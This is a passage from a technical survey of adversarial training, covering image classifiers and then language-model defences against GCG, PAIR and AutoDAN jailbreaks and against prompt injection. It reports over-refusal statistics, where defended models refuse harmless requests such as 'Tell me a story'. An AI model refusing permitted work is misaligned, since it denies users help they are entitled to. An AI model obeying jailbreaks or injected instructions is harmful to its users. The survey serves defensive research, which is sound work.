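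The 16 copies of CIFAR-10 take only about 2.5 GB at one byte per pixel value. The 12 copies of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would take about 2.3 TB at 224 by 224 pixels. Keeping one version of each attack instead of four would cut this to under 0.6 TB, and it lowered robust accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.2 points. Ensemble adversarial training needs less space because its single-step attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which fits in one bit. For ImageNet, this comes to about 24 GB per static model if training always uses the same crop of each picture.

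The gradient penalties in CURE, LLR, GradAlign and TRS need extra memory because the intermediate results behind each penalised gradient have to be kept until the weights are updated, whereas PGD can discard each step's intermediate results before starting the next. The extra memory limits the batch size on a given machine.

### Cost after deployment

Ensemble adversarial training, PubDef and the smoothing methods each produce a single network, which runs as fast as an undefended one. A deployed ensemble needs one forward pass per member for every picture. In a popular service, the extra computation can soon outweigh any difference in training computation. A defender could also use the same computation to run one larger network, but comparisons between ensembles and single networks seldom keep the amount of computation equal.

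CEAR's certificates are far more expensive. With five members and 1,000 noisy copies of a picture, one certified answer takes 5,000 forward passes.

### Lost clean accuracy

Ensemble adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. Inception v3's error rose from 22.0% to 23.6% with two static models and 24.2% with three. Inception ResNet v2's error rose from 19.6% to 20.2%. The smaller increase for the larger network fits the idea that robustness takes up some of a network's capacity, but the two networks also trained with different static models.

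PubDef's clean accuracy was 96.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.3% for an undefended network, and 78.6% on ImageNet, compared with 80.4%. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, from 81.5% to 76.2%.

The 0.2-point drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a favourable result. When Sitawarin and colleagues chose the source models at random, clean accuracy averaged 95.0% to 95.2%, a drop of just over one point. Clean accuracy also depended on how the training loss weighted the attacks. On CIFAR-100, it ranged from 73.5% to 76.2% across weightings, while robust accuracy stayed within two points. On ImageNet, the weighting with the best robust accuracy gave clean accuracy 0.4 points lower than drawing one attack at random.

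Because papers start from different networks, the fairest comparison is between each defended model and the undefended one in the same test. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Undefended | Defended | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubDef | 96.3% | 96.1% | 0.2 |
| DVERGE, three members | 93.9% | 91.3% | 2.6 |
| GAL, three members | 93.9% | 88.3% | 5.6 |
| TRS | 94.1% | 86.7% | 7.4 |
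| Adversarial, PubDef's baseline | 96.3% | 85.3% | 11.0 |
| CURE, WideResNet-28×10 | 94.6% | 83.1% | 11.5 |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 81.2% | 13.7 |
| Adversarial, three members, DVERGE's test | 93.9% | 77.2% | 16.7 |

Architectures and training budgets differ between tests, so gaps of a few points between rows mean little. A method's settings can matter just as much. In PubDef's evaluation, TRS had 90.7% clean accuracy and DVERGE 88.6%, which reverses their order. TRS's own loss of 7.4 points in clean accuracy more than doubles the error rate, although *TRS* describes the loss as negligible.

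CURE has no clear advantage over adversarial training in clean accuracy. It was 1.8 points more accurate with a ResNet-18 but 4.2 points less accurate with the wide network. On SVHN it reached 91.1%, compared with 93% for adversarial training and 96.3% for ordinary training. The adversarial training figure comes from an earlier paper, so the training set-ups may differ. LLR had slightly higher clean accuracy than adversarial training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. GradAlign's penalty reduced clean accuracy more than CURE's did at a budget of 16/255.

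### Why defending only against transfer costs less

The methods that lost the least clean accuracy train on particular attacks from other models. Adversarial training and CURE, which lost the most, try to control the loss for every perturbation within the budget.

Suppose a faint texture changes pixel values by 0.02 and indicates the right label on 95% of pictures. An attacker with a budget of 0.03 and access to the weights can reverse the texture on any picture. To resist this attacker, a model must ignore the texture and lose any accuracy it provided. A transferred attack reverses the texture only if the source model also relies on it in a similar way. If the source model relies on other patterns, the target model can keep using the texture.

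Sitawarin and colleagues make the same argument geometrically. Their 264 transferred attacks can span at most 264 of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image, so the model may still behave badly in the others. PubDef's 0% accuracy under white-box attack is consistent with this, since it suggests the network still relies on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

Training PubDef against fewer source models did not improve its clean accuracy, which suggests that not every extra attack lowers it. Removing one of the four source models left clean accuracy between 94.9% and 95.4%, slightly lower than with all four. Increasing the number to 8, 12 or 24 lowered it by about one point. These differences could be due to chance, and they are small compared with the 11 points that adversarial training lost.

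### The current cost of adversarial training

PubDef had higher clean accuracy than adversarially trained models by 10.8 points on CIFAR-10, 7.4 on CIFAR-100 and 15.6 on ImageNet. Those models date from 2020 to 2022, and the ImageNet one is a ResNet-50 from 2020 with 63.0% clean accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues also used newer and larger public models with adversarial training, such as transformers from 2023, but only as sources of attacks.

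Later figures suggest a smaller loss of accuracy. In tests that Fenaux and colleagues published in 2025, defended models averaged 6.3 points lower clean accuracy than undefended ones on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points lower on ImageNet, far less than the 11.0 and 17.4 points that PubDef's baselines lost. However, the defended and undefended groups contain different architectures, and part of the improvement probably comes from larger networks, which take more computation to train and run. The ImageNet tests also used a perturbation budget of only 4/255, a quarter of that in most transfer tests.

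Recent papers still use multi-step adversarial training as the standard of comparison for other defences. The adversarially trained model in Zimmer and Karame's tests and the CEAT ensemble, both from 2025, each had about 86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. PubDef's clean accuracy is about 8 points higher on CIFAR-10, and about 7 points higher on ImageNet, than that of the average defended model in Fenaux and colleagues' tests.

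## How far the ideas apply to language models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. People usually attack language models with jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in outside text that gets the model to disobey its user. Some adversarial prompts that work on one language model also work on others.

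### What changes when the input is text

An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel's brightness. They can use the gradient to choose which tokens to swap, but a small step along it ends at a point between tokens that doesn't correspond to any text. The attacker has to search through whole tokens instead, and a list of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of length 20. GCG, a widely used attack, searches for a string to add to the end of a request. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that five steps of GCG take 2,570 passes through the model, compared with 20 passes for ten steps of PGD.

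There is also no agreed perturbation budget. Translating a request or putting it in the past tense changes most of its tokens but keeps its meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that both methods still work on models trained to resist far more elaborate attacks. They therefore drop the idea of a small change and require that the model never give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, which is a much larger task than resisting every perturbation within ε.

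The training objective changes too. If x′ is the attacked version of a harmful request, h a harmful answer and s a safe one, a common form is:

min over θ of E[ log p(h | x′) − log p(s | x′) ] − E[ log p(a | u) ]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and u is an ordinary question with answer a. The first average makes the harmful answer less likely and the safe one more likely. A model could do well on it by refusing everything, so the last term rewards useful answers to ordinary questions.

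### Fixed and regenerated prompts

For language models, the closest counterpart to ensemble adversarial training is training on a fixed set of adversarial prompts generated against other models. Because the prompts are generated separately from the model being trained, its training cannot lead to weaker attacks being generated. This was also the main benefit of the separation for image classifiers. The alternative is to regenerate the prompts against the model as it trains.

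*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a standard set of harmful requests for testing. It also introduced R2D2, an early method that regenerates its training prompts by updating GCG strings as the model changes. *MixAT* (2025) reports that GCG failed on all 40 test requests against the R2D2 model but succeeded on 85% of them against Zephyr-7B, a comparable undefended model. Regenerating the prompts did not help much against other types of attack. Persuasive paraphrases of the requests still succeeded 65% of the time, and jailbreaks written by people succeeded 45% of the time.

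*MixAT* also compares fixed and regenerated attacks. Its method trains on paraphrased requests with small perturbations added to the model's internal representation of the text. In the fixed version, all the attacks come from the model as it was before training. At least one test attack succeeded on 25% of requests for Zephyr-7B trained with fixed attacks, and on 15% when it was trained with regenerated ones. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 55% and 25%.

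The Zephyr difference is only four requests out of 40 and could be chance, but the Llama difference is 12. The Llama model trained on fixed attacks also answered more harmless requests (56% compared with 40%), so some of the advantage of regenerating attacks may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

*DARWIN* (2026) made a similar comparison, with equal training budgets, for a guard model, a separate model that flags unsafe content. The guard caught 89.6% of unsafe content after training on a fixed set of attacks, at most 92.5% when an unchanging attacker wrote new attacks during training, and 95.0% when the attacker also kept developing new strategies in response to the guard. On types of attack left out of training, this last guard let through 26%, compared with 49% for a guard whose attacker stayed at 50 strategies.

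Both comparisons favour regenerated attacks, but neither used a varied set of source models. The fixed attacks in *MixAT* came from an earlier state of the same model, and those in *DARWIN* came from a single attacker. None of these studies trained a language model on attacks computed on several static language models, so they do not show whether PubDef's rule for choosing sources would work for language models.

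Hu and colleagues come closest to using a separate source. They start from a harmful answer and use LLaDA-8B, a language model that can fill in any part of a text, to write prompts likely to lead to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 prompts, test them on the model they want to defend, and keep the 16 most effective. Training then adds small perturbations to these 1,600 prompts. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods that used ordinary fixed collections of prompts, which suggests that the variety of a collection matters as well as whether it changes.

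They also prove a bound that resembles the one for ensemble adversarial training:

|R − R′| ≤ 2Mt

R is the average worst-case loss over natural prompts, R′ is the same average over generated prompts, and M is the largest possible loss. The distance t between the two prompt distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With M = 10 and t = 0.2, the averages could differ by 4. Nobody can measure t for natural language, and an attacker who needs only one rare prompt can still succeed when the average loss is low.

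Regenerating attacks does not guarantee variety either. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model together and found that the attacks tended to become alike, which may leave the defender vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used regenerated prompts to train GPT-5-Mini to prioritize instructions from the system first, then the developer, then the user, and finally tool outputs. Each training task gives the model a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret. A separate attacker model then writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it within a limited number of attempts. A short program checks whether the final answer obeyed the high-priority instruction. The attacker does not use gradients, so gradient masking would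 not hinder it.

Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Guo and colleagues did not report a version trained on fixed prompts, so it isn't clear how much the regeneration contributed. Defences that look strong against fixed attacks can lose much of their protection once attackers adapt, as *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found for guard systems.

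### Training against perturbed embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues' method, avoids the search through tokens. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that training can perturb slightly, like pixel values. For a prompt x with embeddings E(x), each attack step is:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ log p(h | E(x) + δ)) ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

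Most perturbed embeddings match no real text, so it was uncertain whether this would protect against real prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues tested it on five models with GCG and two attacks that write more natural prompts, AutoDAN and PAIR. These are the success rates on 40 harmful requests before and after training:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
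| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Protection against GCG and AutoDAN carried over well, but PAIR still worked on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. Similar fine-tuning without perturbations did not meaningfully improve protection on the two models tested, which is good evidence that the perturbations caused the improvement.

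*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation for why this works. The paper studies a simplified transformer that multiplies an input by a matrix W to get its embedding. A change of length r in the input moves the embedding by at most σr, where σ is W's largest singular value (the largest factor by which W can stretch an input). Training against every embedding perturbation up to ε therefore covers every input change up to ε/σ. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 2, it covers every input change up to 0.25.

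Their full theorem gives a robustness bound that improves as ε grows. It also favours a matrix whose singular values are neither very large nor very small, so they add a penalty on the variance of these values. They report a better balance of robustness and usefulness on six real models. The proof covers only linear transformers with continuous inputs, so it does not account for text being discrete.

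CAT trains a model to behave stably in a neighbourhood of each prompt, much as input smoothing does for images. But none of these studies measured smoothness in the sense of β. Xhonneux and colleagues measured the loss that an attack reached inside the ε-ball, and found that CAT made the harmful answer harder to produce there. This loss correlated closely with the loss under GCG across several models (r = 0.99), although the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four models.

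They also trained Gemma 2B with CAPO, a variant of their method, using one attack step instead of ten. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, at least as much as with ten steps. They report this experiment only for GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose candidates. Single-step training can mask gradients, so a test with PAIR, which doesn't need them, would be more convincing.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations inside the network instead of the embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) limits the Euclidean length of these perturbations and finds them with PGD. *MixAT* compares LAT with the other methods on 40 harmful requests. The next table gives the success rates of GCG and PAIR, the share of requests on which at least one of six attacks or a plain request succeeded, and the share of 250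 harmless requests that the model answered:

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, undefended | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| LAT, retrained | 20% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
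| Llama3-8B, undefended | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| LAT, as released | 0% | 20% | 40% | 63.6% |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 40.0% |

CAT and R2D2 look much weaker once the attacker can try several attacks on each request. The LAT result for Zephyr-7B is worse than it looks because the model's score on an easy science test fell from 81.0% to 31.7%. The released Llama3-8B model did much better, but a version retrained with the public code had a 67.5% failure rate instead of 40%.

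MixAT did best because it centres its embedding perturbations on paraphrases of the request as well as on the request itself. It trains on points in R(x) + B, where R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x and B is the ball of allowed perturbations. Training separately on paraphrases and on perturbed requests gave failure rates of 22.5% for Zephyr-7B and 37.5% for Llama3-8B, somewhat higher than MixAT's.

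Three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, so small differences between the success rates in the table mean little.

Perturbing embeddings takes far less computation than searching for text. Xhonneux and colleagues count 166 million passes for R2D2's whole training run and 234,000 for CAT, about 700 times fewer. The difference in cost is smaller, perhaps because GCG can test many candidates in parallel. *MixAT* estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT, $11 with MixAT and $8 with LAT. Replacing a tenth of MixAT's training attacks with GCG ones raised its cost to $80 and cut Zephyr-7B's failure rate from 15% to 7.5%.

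### Refusing harmless requests

Making an image classifier robust lowers its accuracy on clean images. Much of the corresponding loss in language models is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. For example, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". Xhonneux and colleagues think it had learned to refuse the blunt commands common in its harmful training data, regardless of content.

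Common benchmarks can miss this because they often leave out the chat formatting that marks a user's message, and a model may refuse only when that formatting is present. With the formatting added, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions and Zephyr-7B trained with CAT refused 217, while the undefended Zephyr-7B refused none.

CAPO limits how far training pushes the model towards refusing. Its target for the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one, under attack, is a fixed multiple of the original model's odds without an attack, usually e², or about 7.4. Phi-3-Mini answered 90% of a small set of harmless requests when trained with CAPO, compared with 65% when trained with CAT. All three attacks failed against the CAPO-trained model.

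Over-refusal doesn't always rise with robustness. Three models trained with MixAT, differing only in random seed, each had a 12.5% failure rate under attack, but they answered 88%, 74% and 63% of harmless requests. A developer could train several times and keep the most helpful model. Over-refusal also affects larger models. MixAT cut the failure rate of Qwen2.5-32B from 100% to 7.5%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 98.8% to 47.2%.

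Guo and colleagues trained directly against over-refusal by including harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system had labelled as not confidential. GPT-5-Mini's score on similar tasks rose from 79% to 100%, but its score on an outside test of over-refusal fell from 91% to 90%. Its scores on science and maths questions held steady, but in ordinary conversation its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66% and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.
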